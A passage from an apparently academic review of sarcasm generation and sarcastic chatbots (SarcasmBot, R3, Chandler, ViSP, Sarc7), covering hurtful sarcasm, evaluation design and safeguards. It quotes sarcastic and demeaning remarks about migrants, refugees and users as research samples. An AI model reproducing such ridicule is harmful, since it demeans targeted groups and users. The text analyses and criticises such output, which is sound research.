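When sarcasm is about a group, most of its targets may never read it, and its readers may all be bystanders. The remark's effect on the group's standing then matters more than whether a particular person feels hurt.

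Frenda, Cignarella and colleagues (2022), in *The unbearable hurtfulness of sarcasm*, studied Italian tweets about immigration, politics and other topics, each labeled for irony and for sarcasm. The sarcastic tweets tended to use hurtful language that revealed an aggressive intention toward a victim. The other ironic tweets were offensive mainly in hateful contexts.

Sarcasm also appears alongside hate speech in Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. One writer responds to news of an attack on a ticket inspector with "How dare they ask #migrants for a ticket?" and calls for United Nations peacekeepers to protect the rights of these "resources". The wording is respectful, but the tweet portrays migrants as people who expect to travel free and turn violent when somebody objects.

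In these tweets, sarcasm has a strong statistical association with hate speech and is also associated with stereotypes. Non-sarcastic irony is not associated with stereotypes. In news headlines, by contrast, non-sarcastic irony is more closely linked to hate, but the sample of headlines is very small.

Part of this result comes from the definition of sarcasm. The labels follow the narrow definition, which excludes tweets that mock nobody. Under the broad definition, the association between sarcasm and hate would probably look weaker, even though the tweets would be just as hateful.

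In *Sarcasm Beyond Hate Speech*, Erbaysal Filibeli and Ertuna (2021) examined Facebook comments about Syrian refugees in Turkey. They read the first 100 comments under each of ten widely shared posts that fact-checkers had found to be false, such as one claiming that Syrians could enter universities without an exam. They classified 199 of the 1,000 comments as hate speech, 259 as discriminatory and 110 as sarcastic. A comment could be in more than one category.

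Some users sarcastically told refugees to leave, as in "brother, the border is just there!" Others pretended to admire or envy them. Under the post about universities, one user wrote, "Syrians are king!" In 16 comments, people joked about going to Syria, becoming Syrian and coming back to enjoy the supposed privileges. Another user suggested giving each household a refugee to feed, as if refugees were pets.

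Erbaysal Filibeli and Ertuna argue that such comments are not "innocent jokes" but part of a cycle in which contempt makes discrimination and physical violence seem acceptable. They describe how a mob in Istanbul destroyed Syrian homes and shops in 2019 after a false story spread on social media. Their study doesn't show that sarcasm contributed to this danger, because they analysed what people wrote, not what readers then believed or did. They also chose false posts about refugees, so their figures don't measure how common such sarcasm is elsewhere on Facebook.

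Some of the 110 sarcastic comments mocked the Turkish government rather than refugees. One user, responding to a false report that people could go to prison for sharing videos of Syrians, wrote that this, if true, was "the beginning of sultanate". Another joked about getting a death sentence for what was already on their Facebook page. Erbaysal Filibeli and Ertuna suggest that sarcasm gives people some protection where open criticism of the authorities can lead to prosecution. A generator that refused all political sarcasm would also deny people this protection.

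Ironic racist comments that Greeks and Greek Cypriots posted in 2015 and 2016 served to insult or humiliate people because of their ethnic identity, to create or strengthen bad feelings towards a group, or to spread beliefs that people could use to justify mistreating it. Only the first purpose requires a member of the group to read the comment. Greek Cypriots also used their own dialect and drew on local stereotypes, so a developer who checked a generator only in standard Greek might miss some of their irony.

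Irony makes it easier to demean a group and then deny having done so. Someone who writes "Syrians are king!" leaves the claim that refugees receive too much to be supplied by readers who already believe it, and who perhaps enjoy being in on the joke. If somebody objects, the writer can reply that he praised Syrians or that he was only joking. The person who objects then has to spell out the insult and may look humourless for doing so. Software also struggles to recognise such comments, because their words are positive.

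Schmid (2023), in *Humorous hate speech on social media*, studied how people respond to memes that combine humour with contempt for a group. Schmid first showed seven such memes to 41 social media users in Germany, who said aloud what they were thinking. In an experiment, 65 people then classified humorous and non-humorous hate speech as hostile or not, and were less likely to see the humorous kind as hostile.

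Some of the people Schmid interviewed became more troubled as they looked at the memes. One meme joked about George Floyd, whom a police officer killed in Minneapolis in 2020. A participant who recognised the format at first thought she was supposed to laugh, but found the meme oppressive once she noticed Floyd's face. Others laughed anyway. A 21-year-old active in a meme community said, "Desensitization is kind of going on."

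In Filik and colleagues' experiments, reflection made ironic criticism seem less hurtful, but for some of Schmid's participants it made a joke worse. These findings are compatible, because a person who thinks again may realise that Ray was being playful in the jar example, or that a meme is about a killing. All the people Schmid interviewed were white, so they responded to racist memes as bystanders. Members of the targeted group might have needed less time to notice the contempt.

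### When the speaker is a machine

In all the experiments on criticism described above, the speaker was a person whose reasons for the remark participants could consider. A sarcasm generator may have no such reasons. Under the narrow definition, its output would then be sarcasm only if someone else intended the ridicule.

Sometimes it is easy to find someone who intended the ridicule. The office worker who ordered the tribute wanted to make fun of his colleague Jim, and he used the program much as he might have used a rude greeting card. SarcasmBot's builders had never met Jim, but they at least intended the program to mock somebody, since they wrote a pattern that calls people a film star "minus talent". But nobody intended R3's remark about ugliness to mock the user or her mother.

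Some people would say that the program itself has the intention. A language model told to add "biting asides" produces hurtful words, and it is natural to describe it as trying to be cutting. Philosophers disagree about whether such behaviour is enough for real intention. The asides may be sarcasm in the narrow sense if it is, and are otherwise only irony that looks like sarcasm, but the user reads the same words in both cases.

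A program's ridicule can hurt its target whether or not the program has opinions. An insult can hurt because of what it claims about the target, and also because it reveals what the speaker thinks of them. If a friend implies that you are stupid, you may worry both that he is right and that he despises you. When the insult comes from a program, a person who is sure that the program has no opinions can dismiss the second worry but not the first. The first might be worse if she thinks the program is impartial, or milder if she remembers that it knows almost nothing about her.

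Kruger and colleagues found that a teaser's goodwill often fails to comfort the target, which is another reason to doubt that a program's mere lack of malice will protect people. The comparison is imperfect because targets often did not notice the teaser's goodwill, whereas most users know they are talking to a machine.

The two-stage account could support either view of machine sarcasm. If people feel better about irony once they have thought of a friendly motive for it, a program without motives offers none, and the first, more painful reaction may last. But thinking "it's only a program" may ease the hurt just as well as thinking of a friendly motive. Researchers could test this by giving people the same sarcastic reply and telling half of them that a person wrote it and the other half that a program did. They would have to ask how the reply made people feel, not whether people find sarcasm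 appropriate in a chatbot.

Research on advertising suggests that people respond to teasing from something that isn't a person. *Brand Teasing* (2024) argues that people see teasing as uniquely human, so a brand that teases them seems more human. Friendly teasing makes them feel more connected to the brand, whereas hostile teasing reminds them of unpleasant people and drives them away. A company's social media account has human writers, so the comparison with a chatbot is inexact. But if chatbots have the same effect, the sarcasm that builders hoped would make them more human would also encourage users to treat the program as somebody whose opinion of them matters, which would make its insults more personal.

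A generated remark can demean its target whatever the target believes about machines. If a pupil posts a program's mocking description of a classmate, the class can laugh at it and remember it without thinking the program meant anything. A person who makes a cruel ironic remark can deny having meant it. When a program writes the remark, there may be nobody who has to make that denial, because the pupil can say the program wrote it and the developer can say the pupil asked for it.

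It is therefore more useful to ask what people could have foreseen than what the program meant. A driver who doesn't intend to hit anyone is still responsible for speeding past a school. A developer may likewise be responsible for a remark that nobody intended, if the program was likely to produce something like it. The people who rated Chandler's replies had a warning beforehand, but people who meet a sarcastic chatbot in ordinary life, or find its words about them in somebody else's post, may get none.

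## What evaluations of sarcasm generators reward

The people who rated Chandler's replies had agreed to see hurtful content, but nobody asked them whether any reply was hurtful. The published evaluations of SarcasmBot and R3 didn't measure hurtfulness either. Researchers use evaluations to decide which version of a program to keep, so if they don't measure hurtfulness, they may keep a more hurtful version.

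### The questions

In all three evaluations, people rated how sarcastic each text was (its sarcasm score), along with a few other qualities.

| System | Material | Raters | Questions | Highest mean sarcasm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SarcasmBot | Replies to 31 inputs | Three people | Is it coherent, grammatical, sarcastic? (yes or no) | 0.806 out of 1 |
| R3 | Paraphrases of 150 sentences | Three online workers per paraphrase | How sarcastic, creative, funny, grammatical is it? (1 to 5) | 3.23 |
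| Chandler | Replies to 250 tweets | Three online participants per tweet | How sarcastic, funny, coherent, specific is it? (0 to 4) | 2.1 |

SarcasmBot also scored 0.698 for coherence and 0.903 for grammar. Its raters did not agree very well about sarcasm, with a kappa of 0.335, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Joshi and colleagues then showed four other people each of SarcasmBot's replies beside one from ALICE, an older chatbot that does not specialise in sarcasm, and asked them which was SarcasmBot's. Most of the four chose correctly for 71 percent of the inputs. One of SarcasmBot's replies, to a question about a man called Greg, compares liking him to appreciating "Zero accountability people". An insult like this probably makes a program easier to tell apart from a polite chatbot, so it would help in the comparison with ALICE without lowering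 the program's ratings.

Chakrabarty and colleagues evaluated R3 by having workers rate six versions of each sentence, including one written by a person. The human-written sarcasm scored 3.57, a little above R3's 3.23. In direct comparisons, R3 beat the human version on sarcasm for 34 percent of the sentences and lost for 55 percent.

The ratings of individual outputs are more revealing. When R3 added "Ugly goes down to the bone" to "I inherited great genes from my mother", the humour score rose from 2.0 to 3.6 and the creativity score from 2.6 to 4.0. When R3 added the sentence about a night in a police cell to "It is fun to date a drug addict", the humour score rose from 2.0 to 4.6, although the sarcasm score fell from 5.0 to 4.3.

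An added sentence can raise the humour score without ridiculing anybody. The one about stomach ache as a side effect of fast food raised it from 3.6 to 5.0, while the one about vomiting at the smell of burnt popcorn lowered it slightly. The four printed examples show that an unkind line can earn good marks, and raters had no separate question where they could mark it down for being unkind. But the researchers chose which examples to print, and four selected examples can't show that raters prefer ridicule.

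The evaluation in *Chandler* also measured, without raters, the share of a program's replies that differed from one another. SarcasmBot scored 0.14, while the two best versions of Chandler scored 0.80. Variety makes a chatbot less tedious but also makes insults harder to foresee. A developer can read all 28 different replies that SarcasmBot gave to the 250 tweets and delete the nasty ones.

In the more recent evaluation, Gao and colleagues test whether a person recognises the type of sarcasm the prompt requested. When the requested type is "obnoxious", a rude remark about somebody counts as a success and a gentle one as a failure. Their prompt settings for this type include high "shock value" and the emotion of disgust. This design at least makes the demand for rudeness explicit, so a developer who doesn't want obnoxious sarcasm can leave that type out and request the self-deprecating type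 instead. The remark about marinating in perfume would then count as a failure.

### Whether people want sarcastic replies

In *Should a Chatbot be Sarcastic?*, Oprea and colleagues also asked people how appropriate it was to answer a message sarcastically at all, and which of the replies they would use themselves. The other evaluations include neither question.

The 250 messages were tweets in which people described something they had done. A classifier sorted them by sentiment into five groups of 50, from very negative to very positive. Each participant saw one tweet with seven replies in random order. Four replies came from Chandler, one from SarcasmBot, one from the non-sarcastic program DialoGPT, and one from R3, which rewrote DialoGPT's reply. Participants rated each reply from 0 to 4 for sarcasm, humour, coherence and specificity, and chose their favourite. They then rated the appropriateness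 of sarcasm on the same scale.

Oprea and colleagues ran this survey once with Chandler's complete replies, once without the pragmatic insincerity, and once without the emphasis and exclamations. Each survey had three participants per tweet.

The participants' information sheet describes a different procedure, in which people could skip up to ten tweets they thought unsuitable for sarcasm. The sheet may reflect an earlier plan, since the results include many tweets that participants thought inappropriate for sarcasm.

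Sarcasm seemed most appropriate in reply to positive tweets, significantly more than in reply to very positive or very negative ones. But even for positive tweets, the mean score was below 2, the midpoint of the scale. When Oprea and colleagues compared the tweets with the highest and lowest scores, they found that sarcasm was more acceptable in reply to jokes and less acceptable in reply to tweets about family. "I was a single mom with a sick child" and "I had a wonderful day thanks to my husband" both scored 0. R3 and the system of Mishra and colleagues rewrite only negative sentences, so they were designed for messages that people do not especially want answered with sarcasm.

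More than half of the replies that participants chose as their favourites were ones they had rated as not at all sarcastic, and more than half were ones they had rated as not at all funny. Participants chose DialoGPT's replies about 44 percent of the time. Even in the 80 cases where a participant had rated sarcasm as clearly appropriate (a 3 or 4), the favourites were mostly at the unsarcastic end of the scale.

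Oprea and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts from a reply's ratings whether it will be the favourite. Coherence helped most. The effect of sarcasm depended on the other ratings. With *h* for humour, *s* for specificity and *c* for coherence, one extra point of sarcasm changes the log-odds of being chosen by about

−0.133 + 0.118*h* − 0.062*s* − 0.062*c*

For a reply with a specificity of 1 and a coherence of 2, more sarcasm lowers the log-odds, and therefore the chance, of winning when humour is below about 2.7. SarcasmBot had the highest average humour score of any system, at 0.8. So people liked sarcasm when it was funny, but these programs were seldom funny enough. The 2.7 figure is rough because the effects of specificity and coherence on sarcasm were barely significant.

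The negative sign in front of *s* means that people tended to avoid sarcasm very specific to the message. In about 14 percent of the cases with Chandler's complete replies, the favourite was a reply that the participant had rated 3 or 4 for sarcasm. For most kinds of tweet, these favourites came most often from SarcasmBot, whose replies, such as "How exciting! Yawn!", would fit almost any message. Specific sarcasm may feel more personal and be harder to shrug off than generic replies like these. But Chandler's specific replies were also clumsy, and people may have disliked them for that reason. Asking participants how hurtful they found the replies would have helped to separate these explanations.

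The study also never put participants in the position of the person receiving the sarcasm. The instructions told them to imagine that someone called "PersonX" had made the statement the replies answered, so they read the replies as bystanders. When they chose a favourite, they were to pick the reply they would use, which put them in the speaker's position. If people judge a chatbot's irony more harshly as its target than as its speaker, as Toplak and Katz found for irony between people, the study may underestimate how much users would dislike sarcastic replies to their own messages.

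### Replies about the user's character

Chandler's four versions use different inferences about the user, and people rated some more sarcastic than others. The table gives mean sarcasm scores, on the 0-to-4 scale, for the complete replies and for replies with one device removed.

| What the reply mentions | Complete reply | Without insincerity | Without emphasis and exclamations |
|---|---|---|---|
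| What kind of person the user seems to be | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| What the user needed to do beforehand | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| How the user feels | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| What happens to the user next | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

DialoGPT scored 0.6 for sarcasm and SarcasmBot 2.5. Chandler's most sarcastic replies were those about the user's personal attributes, so a developer who wanted the highest sarcasm score would choose the version that produced them. That version also implied that a user was stupid because she had run out of characters.

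This fits Lee and Katz's finding that ridicule makes a remark seem a better example of sarcasm. A remark about what someone is like has an obvious victim, while a remark about what will happen to them next may not have one.

But the scores do not prove that ridicule made the difference. Replies about attributes can be ironic praise, like the one to the marathon winner. They were also slightly more coherent than the replies about feelings or later events, and people may find it easier to recognize sarcasm in a reply that makes sense. Oprea and colleagues did not sort the attributes into flattering and unflattering ones, though this would take little work because the replies and ratings already exist. If replies about unflattering attributes received higher sarcasm scores, that would be good evidence that the score rewards ridicule.

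The variant without insincerity, however, was the second most popular after DialoGPT, with about 20 percent of the choices. Its replies about attributes state openly what the program has inferred, for example that the user is very competitive. Such replies can be open insults or compliments, but the variant's popularity would be surprising if it had mostly produced insults.

### How data carry a definition

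Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers also use detectors, which are programs that estimate how sarcastic a text is. A detector learns from labelled examples. If most of the examples labelled as sarcastic ridicule people, the detector can learn to associate sarcasm with ridicule, even if nobody programs it to.

*Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2024) compares four collections of texts labeled for sarcasm. Some have author labels, where the writer says whether the text was sarcastic, and some have third-party labels, where other readers decide. The last column of the table gives F-scores for three language models trained and tested on the same collection. An F-score combines how much of the sarcasm a model finds with how often it is right when it labels a text sarcastic, and a perfect score is 1.

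| Collection | Source | Labels | Typical style | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm Corpus V2 | Online debate forums | Third-party | Aggressive and provocative | 0.77 to 0.80 |
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | Replies to imagined situations | Both | Friendly mocking | 0.65 to 0.68 (author), 0.69 to 0.73 (third-party) |
| MUStARD | Television comedies | Third-party | Friendly mocking | 0.43 to 0.63 |
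| iSarcasmEval | Tweets | Author | Self-deprecating | 0.41 to 0.59 |

The collections differ greatly in tone. The debate posts cover subjects such as abortion, religion and gun control, and many attack an opponent. A typical tweet from iSarcasmEval is "The control button just fell off my laptop. How symbolic for my life." For the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, people imagined that a friend had given them a watering can for their birthday, although they owned no plants. One answered, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower."

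The most aggressive collection was also the easiest for the models. Jang and Frassinelli suggest that because people on forums have only text to express themselves, they use words that clearly signal sarcasm, including words of aggression and negative emotion. To check this, they compared the sarcastic posts that only a model trained on the same collection recognised with those that only models trained elsewhere recognised. Among the debate posts, the first group contained more anger words and swearwords.

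Aggression may not be the only reason for the high scores. Sarcasm Corpus V2 is also the largest of the four collections, nine people labelled each post, and its posts average 49 words, compared with 18 or fewer in the others. Longer posts give a detector more clues. Still, a researcher who chose the training data that produced the highest detector scores would choose the angriest collection. The resulting detector would work poorly on the other collections, where models trained on the debate posts scored only 0.37 to 0.54.

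It also matters who labels the tweets. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019), whose collection of tweets was the forerunner of iSarcasmEval, compared writers' labels with readers' labels. Three readers labelled each tweet in the test set, and the majority decided. The readers missed 26 of the 87 tweets (30 percent) that the writers had meant sarcastically, and 50 of the 111 tweets they called sarcastic (45 percent) were not meant that way. Measured against the writers' labels, the readers had an F-score of 0.616. The best program scored 0.364, although it had scored 0.874 on a collection that used hashtags as labels.

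One tweet shows why readers struggle to recognize sarcasm. It thanks somebody for being "so entertaining" at a book signing in Edinburgh. According to the writer, the author at the signing had accused her of lying about her travel plans and embarrassed her in front of a large audience. A reader who doesn't know this could easily take the tweet as sincere thanks.

Third-party labels favour sarcasm that strangers can recognise from the words alone, which is easier with an angry forum post than with a quiet joke about an empty fridge. This may push a detector towards the narrow definition even if the labellers had never heard of it. Jang and Frassinelli found that models always did better with third-party labels than with author labels for the same replies, which gives researchers who want high scores a reason to prefer third-party labels.

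Datasets in which writers label their own tweets include more sarcasm without an obvious victim. Of the 777 sarcastic tweets in iSarcasm, a linguist put 324 into the category that requires criticism of an addressee. The other 453 were irony, satire, exaggeration and the like. Some of these mock people too, but a detector trained on all 777 would learn from many tweets in which the writer was only complaining about life.

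### Rewarding a detector's score

A detector can do more than measure a generator's output. Researchers can also use its score to train the generator, as Mishra and colleagues did in 2019. ViSP, the generator that Wang and colleagues built in 2025, does this more thoroughly. It receives a picture and the name of a target, and it writes a sarcastic comment. A detector called DIP, which looks for clashes of fact and feeling between a picture and its text, is involved at every stage:

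1. **Choosing the data.** Wang and colleagues took sarcastic posts from two existing collections and removed those that DIP scored below 0.5. This eliminated about 1,900 of 6,900 posts.
2. **Training.** For each picture, ViSP writes five candidates and DIP scores them. The training pushes the program towards the candidate with the highest score and away from the other four.
3. **Writing.** When somebody uses the finished program, it again writes five candidates and outputs the one that DIP scores highest.
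4. **Evaluation.** Wang and colleagues compare DIP's scores for ViSP's comments with its scores for the posts in their collection.

Part of the training uses a method called proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts a program to earn more of a reward without changing too abruptly. For a comment *y* about an input *x*, the quantity it tries to increase is

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π_RL(*y* | *x*) / π_SFT(*y* | *x*)]

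Here *r* is DIP's score. The fraction compares the program's current probability of writing the comment with that of a slower-changing copy of the program, and β sets the penalty for moving away from that copy. No term represents harm, so a comment that humiliates its target counts as just as good as one that gently teases them if DIP gives both the same score.

The sarcasm detector DIP gave ViSP's comments an average score of 0.898 and the posts in the collection 0.770. Wang and colleagues conclude that ViSP's sarcasm is of higher quality than the original data. But ViSP was almost guaranteed to score higher, because it had trained on DIP's scores and then submitted only the best of five attempts to the same detector. They also measured how much ViSP's wording overlapped with the original posts, but this doesn't show whether a comment is sarcastic or cruel. They report no human ratings,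 though they acknowledge that a poor detector could introduce bias.

One such bias could be towards aggression. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have tested it on a sarcasm generator. If a detector has learned to treat angry words as a sign of sarcasm, as models trained on debate posts probably have, it will tend to score an angry candidate higher than an equally ironic but friendly one. Choosing the highest-scoring of five candidates will then favour angry ones, and training on those choices will make the next five angrier, even if the developer never asks for aggression.

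If a language model judges a sarcasm generator's output, it could reward a plain insult by mistaking it for sarcasm. Gao and colleagues give one example of this kind of mistake. In a scene from a television comedy, one friend teases another with "Like you, you big liar!" People labelled the line as not sarcastic, but all five of the language models they tested classified it as obnoxious sarcasm.

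ViSP may not have this problem, because DIP looks for clashes between a picture and its text, and a comment can clash with a picture without being angry. Wang and colleagues don't report whether DIP's scores rise with hostile language. If a detector were trained on self-deprecating tweets instead, the same process might produce a generator that constantly outputs self-deprecating remarks. The danger depends on what the detector has learned, which a developer could check in an afternoon by scoring matched pairs of friendly and hostile ironic remarks.

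The closest actual test used jokes. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) gave six language models the openings of 10,000 Reddit jokes and had them write the punchlines. The openings were harmless, but the original punchlines relied on stereotypes. Each model wrote five punchlines per opening, and a program trained on Reddit users' votes picked the funniest. ViSP's final step is much the same, but uses a sarcasm score instead of a humour score.

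Among the winning jokes, those with stereotypes or toxic language tended to have higher humour scores. The difference averaged about 6 or 7 percent across the models, and for individual models it reached 10 percent for stereotypes and 20 percent for toxicity. Human judgements showed a similar pattern. In a separate set of satirical headlines, stereotypes were up to 10 percent more common in those people had found funny. Dogra and colleagues warn against optimising for funniness alone.

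This makes the inference about sarcasm more plausible, but the experiment has limits. The openings came from jokes that used stereotypes, so they may have prompted more stereotypes. Toxicity was also hard to measure, with one classifier rating 71 percent of the models' ordinary punchlines toxic and a language model judge rating 35 percent toxic. The experiment selected among finished jokes without training the models on the winners, so it can't show how far repeated training would push the models.

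### Who the raters are

Human raters can notice cruelty that a detector misses, but what they notice depends on who they are. Loakman and colleagues found 17 papers from 2018 to 2023 that had people judge machine-written humour, irony or sarcasm. Only 7 gave any demographic information about the raters. Four reported how well the raters knew the language, four reported where they lived or came from, and one reported their education. None reported age, gender or social class.

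Even when researchers gave this information, it was often limited. In the paper that reported education, Mishra and colleagues said only that their two raters had a better understanding of the language and of "socio-cultural diversities". Oprea and colleagues reprinted their information sheet in 2022 but blanked out the participants' country. The matching sheet in *Chandler* names the United Kingdom.

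Twelve of the 17 papers reported how raters were recruited, and in all twelve the raters came from websites where people do small tasks for pay. Loakman and colleagues cite research suggesting that such workers may try to give the answers they think a researcher wants, in the hope of getting more work. A worker who sees that the task is about sarcasm may therefore rate replies as more sarcastic than she finds them. She may also hesitate to report that a reply is nasty if the form has no place to say so.

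Loakman and colleagues worry mostly about whether raters understand the language, and they cite a study in which older people were worse at recognising sarcasm. But when a paper doesn't describe its raters, readers also can't tell whether the panel was likely to notice hurtful jokes. If a program jokes that something is "80% halal", a panel without any Muslims may judge the joke harmless. Similarly, raters aged 25 may find a joke about somebody's age funnier than raters aged 70 do.

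To fix this, Loakman and colleagues propose that every paper include an "evaluation statement". It would report the number of raters, how the researchers recruited and paid them, their age, gender, languages and cultural background, the definitions they worked with, their training and how well they agreed. This would be an improvement, but the list doesn't include asking raters whether an output ridicules or hurts anybody, so researchers could complete every item without finding out whether their program does either.

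### Three outputs under three standards

Three outputs from the older systems show how much depends on what an evaluation counts as success. Each is a real output, and each comes from a different program:

- R3 rewrote a complaint about popcorn as "Burnt popcorn is lovely. The smell made me want to vomit."
- SarcasmBot, asked about Parliament's new immigration reforms, called them the best "in the history of humankind".
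- Chandler told the user who had run out of characters, "Yay! You're not a very unintelligent person, that's for sure."

Since the programs may not intend anything, the table treats an output as ridicule if an ordinary reader would take it that way.

| Output | Narrow definition | Broad definition | Broad definition with a ban on hurting people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | Failure | Success | Success |
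| Immigration reforms | Success | Success | Success |
| User's intelligence | Success | Success | Failure |

The popcorn remark is ironic, but it isn't sarcasm under the narrow definition because it complains about a smell without ridiculing anyone or anything. The workers who rated it for Chakrabarty and colleagues still gave it 4.6 out of 5 for sarcasm, compared with 3.3 for a human-written version of the same complaint.

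The remark about the reforms ridicules a policy, which is enough to make it sarcasm under Loakman and colleagues' version of the narrow definition. The ban also permits it, unless hurting politicians' pride counts as a violation. Țurcan and Filik would probably call it sarcasm only if it targeted the people behind the reforms.

Chandler's remark ridicules the person who reads it, so it succeeds under the narrow definition and fails under the ban. The verdict under the ban is the least certain in the table because it depends on the user's reaction, and some users would laugh at a program that tried to insult them so awkwardly.

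Under the broad definition, all three outputs succeed, so an evaluation that used it would score them the same. Under the narrow definition and under the ban, two of the three succeed. A paper that reported only the success rate would give the same figure for both, although they classify the output about the popcorn and the one about the user's intelligence differently.

Asking raters separate questions would avoid this. They could say how ironic a reply is and whom, if anyone, it makes look ridiculous. To measure hurt, researchers could ask people to write messages about their own day, show them the program's replies and ask how the replies made them feel. This would put the participants in the place of PersonX. A developer could then apply any of the three standards to the same set of answers.

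## Technical ways to keep generated sarcasm from hurting people

Developers can ask people how a sarcastic reply made them feel, but this identifies hurtful remarks only after the program has written them. To prevent such remarks, developers can restrict when the program is sarcastic, whom it mocks and in what tone, and can check each remark before anyone reads it. Researchers have built versions of all these safeguards, but mostly for purposes other than safety, so they have seldom measured whether the safeguards prevent hurt feelings.

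### Deciding when to be sarcastic

The simplest safeguard is a classifier that checks the conversation before the program replies and blocks sarcasm at bad moments, such as when the user has just reported a death. The information sheet in *Chandler* warned raters about texts on bereavement, lost friends, break-ups, failed exams and health problems, and these topics can serve as a starting list of such moments.

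*Automatic Generation of Rhetorical Questions and Its Application to a Chatbot* (Sun, 2021), a master's thesis supervised by Akira Utsumi, describes a chatbot with a classifier of this kind. The classifier uses the last two messages to choose between a literal reply, a sarcastic reply and a rhetorical question. DialoGPT writes a literal reply, and if the classifier has chosen sarcasm, R3 rewrites it.

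Sun trained the classifier on conversations from Twitter and Reddit, where the correct answer was the type of reply a person had given. The best version was right 43 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing among the three types. That figure overstates how well it would work as an off switch, because it recognised only 40 percent of the conversations in which a person had replied literally. In the other 60 percent it chose sarcasm or a rhetorical question, and about three quarters of the rhetorical questions in Sun's data were sarcastic.

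Online workers then rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were in 42 conversations, on a five-point scale. Where the classifier had chosen a literal reply, literal replies averaged 3.42 and sarcastic ones 3.15. Where it had chosen sarcasm, literal replies averaged 3.46 and sarcastic ones 3.42. The classifier had some success in finding conversations where sarcasm was more appropriate, but literal replies did just as well there. Similarly, people in the 2022 user study mostly preferred unsarcastic replies, even to messages they thought suited sarcasm.

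A current language model would probably recognise news of a death much more reliably. But a better model would not fix the labels, which record when people on Twitter and Reddit were sarcastic, presumably sometimes about illness and failure. A safety classifier would need labels that record when people minded the sarcasm.

One of the two possible mistakes is also more serious than the other. A literal reply where a joke would have been welcome is a little dull, but a joke about somebody's dead father may be unforgivable. A developer should therefore allow sarcasm only when the classifier is very confident, and accept that this will be rare.

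Even a perfect classifier of sensitive topics would let some hurtful remarks through. "I ran out of characters" is a harmless message, so the switch would leave sarcasm on, and Chandler would imply that the user was stupid. The classifier also would not stop the office worker who wants a sarcastic tribute to his colleague's presentations, because his request involves nothing sad.

### Choosing the target

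A program could mock late trains, printers or itself instead of people. ViSP, the generator that comments on pictures, already takes the name of its target as input, so a developer could restrict it to targets that are not people. Wang and colleagues mention one such target, "7:22 7w not coming", which seems to be a missing bus.

Training a system to identify what sarcasm ridicules requires examples with labelled targets. Goel, Chauhan and Akhtar (2025) labelled the targets of 3,510 sarcastic posts by hand for *Target-Augmented Shared Fusion-based Multimodal Sarcasm Explanation Generation*. Each label is a short phrase for the "entity, phenomenon, concept, or fact" that the post ridicules. It must leave out anything the sarcasm does not target directly, and if two phrases describe the same target, the labeller uses the shorter and simpler one. In one post, the writer thanks North Carolina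 after worrying that they wouldn't hit any traffic. The label is "traffic in north carolina".

Goel and colleagues' rules make sense for labels meant to help a program explain sarcasm, but they would work less well for safety. The natural label for the target of "Wow, what an *interesting* outfit you've chosen" is the outfit, so a program that avoided only targets labelled as people could still produce the remark. It could also produce a tweet that mocks migrants by referring to train tickets. A safety label would have to record who is likely to feel mocked, even if the remark never mentions them.

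The safest target for generated sarcasm is probably the program itself, since nobody is hurt when a chatbot calls its own bad arithmetic a triumph. But self-mocking jokes often compare the speaker to other people, and the comparison can hurt them. For example, "My memory is superb, for a patient on a dementia ward" mocks the chatbot but would upset many families of people with dementia.

Choosing the target is also of little use to a paraphraser like R3. If a user types a complaint about a neighbour, the program can mock the neighbour or decline, but sarcasm about the weather would not paraphrase the complaint. No study seems to have tested whether impersonal targets make generated sarcasm less hurtful, although the experiment would be easy to run with a program that takes its target from the prompt.

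### Choosing the type

Gao and colleagues control the tone of sarcasm instead. They took their seven types from earlier studies of classroom talk and interviews. Four annotators then used the types to label 690 lines from MUStARD, a collection of television dialogue. A label stood if at least three annotators agreed on it; otherwise the group discussed the line and voted. A fifth annotator labelled all the lines independently and agreed fairly well with the result (kappa = 0.67).

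Sarc7 generates sarcasm of a given type by putting fixed settings in the prompt. Incongruity, rated from 1 to 10, is how badly the words fit the situation, and shock value is the intensity of the sarcasm. The prompt also specifies an emotion and how much the remark should depend on the earlier conversation. The last column of the table, which is not from Sarc7, shows who is most likely to feel mocked by the example.

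| Type | Example from Sarc7 | Incongruity | Shock value | Emotion | Who might feel mocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-deprecating | "I'm a genius — I only failed twice!" | 3–5 | Low | Sadness | The speaker |
| Brooding | "Sure, I'd love to stay late again" | 5–7 | Medium | Anger | The boss |
| Deadpan | "That's just the best news I've heard all day." | 4–6 | Low | Neutral | Perhaps whoever brought the news |
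| Polite | "Wow, what an *interesting* outfit you've chosen." | 3–5 | Low | Happiness | The person wearing it |
| Obnoxious | "Nice driving! Did you get your license in a cereal box?" | 6–9 | High | Disgust | The driver |
| Raging | "I *love* being yelled at in meetings!" | 7–9 | High | Anger | Whoever yells |
| Manic | "Who needs food or sleep anyway?!" | 5–7 | High | Surprise | Nobody |

With these settings, 72 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 100 remarks were of the requested type, compared with 52 for a plain prompt. For example, when asked for raging sarcasm with the plain prompt, the model wrote a mild joke about staying up until 3 a.m. With the settings, it wrote an outburst about a new rule that made staff document their bathroom breaks.

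A developer can steer the tone of sarcasm reasonably well with a prompt, even with settings that Gao and colleagues chose by intuition. This doesn't show that steering protects anyone, because the judge rated the type of sarcasm and not its hurtfulness. The types also describe how a remark sounds more than whom it hurts. For example, banning every type with high shock value would remove the complaint about being yelled at but allow the remark about the outfit.

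Allowing only self-deprecating sarcasm would be safer, but the example in the table would still hurt someone who had just failed for the third time. Even with the better prompt, 28 of the 100 remarks were not of the type requested. A program could check each remark's type after generating it, but the models that Gao and colleagues tested would have been unreliable at this. With the emotion-based prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised only 39 percent of the obnoxious lines in the television dialogue, and its most common mistake was to call them deadpan.

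### Telling the model not to offend

The most direct way to instruct a model is to ask for a joke that offends nobody. Dogra and colleagues tried this with two of the models in their experiment on Reddit jokes by adding "without being offensive" to the prompt.

| Model | Stereotypes, ordinary prompt | Stereotypes, non-offensive prompt | Toxic, ordinary prompt | Toxic, non-offensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
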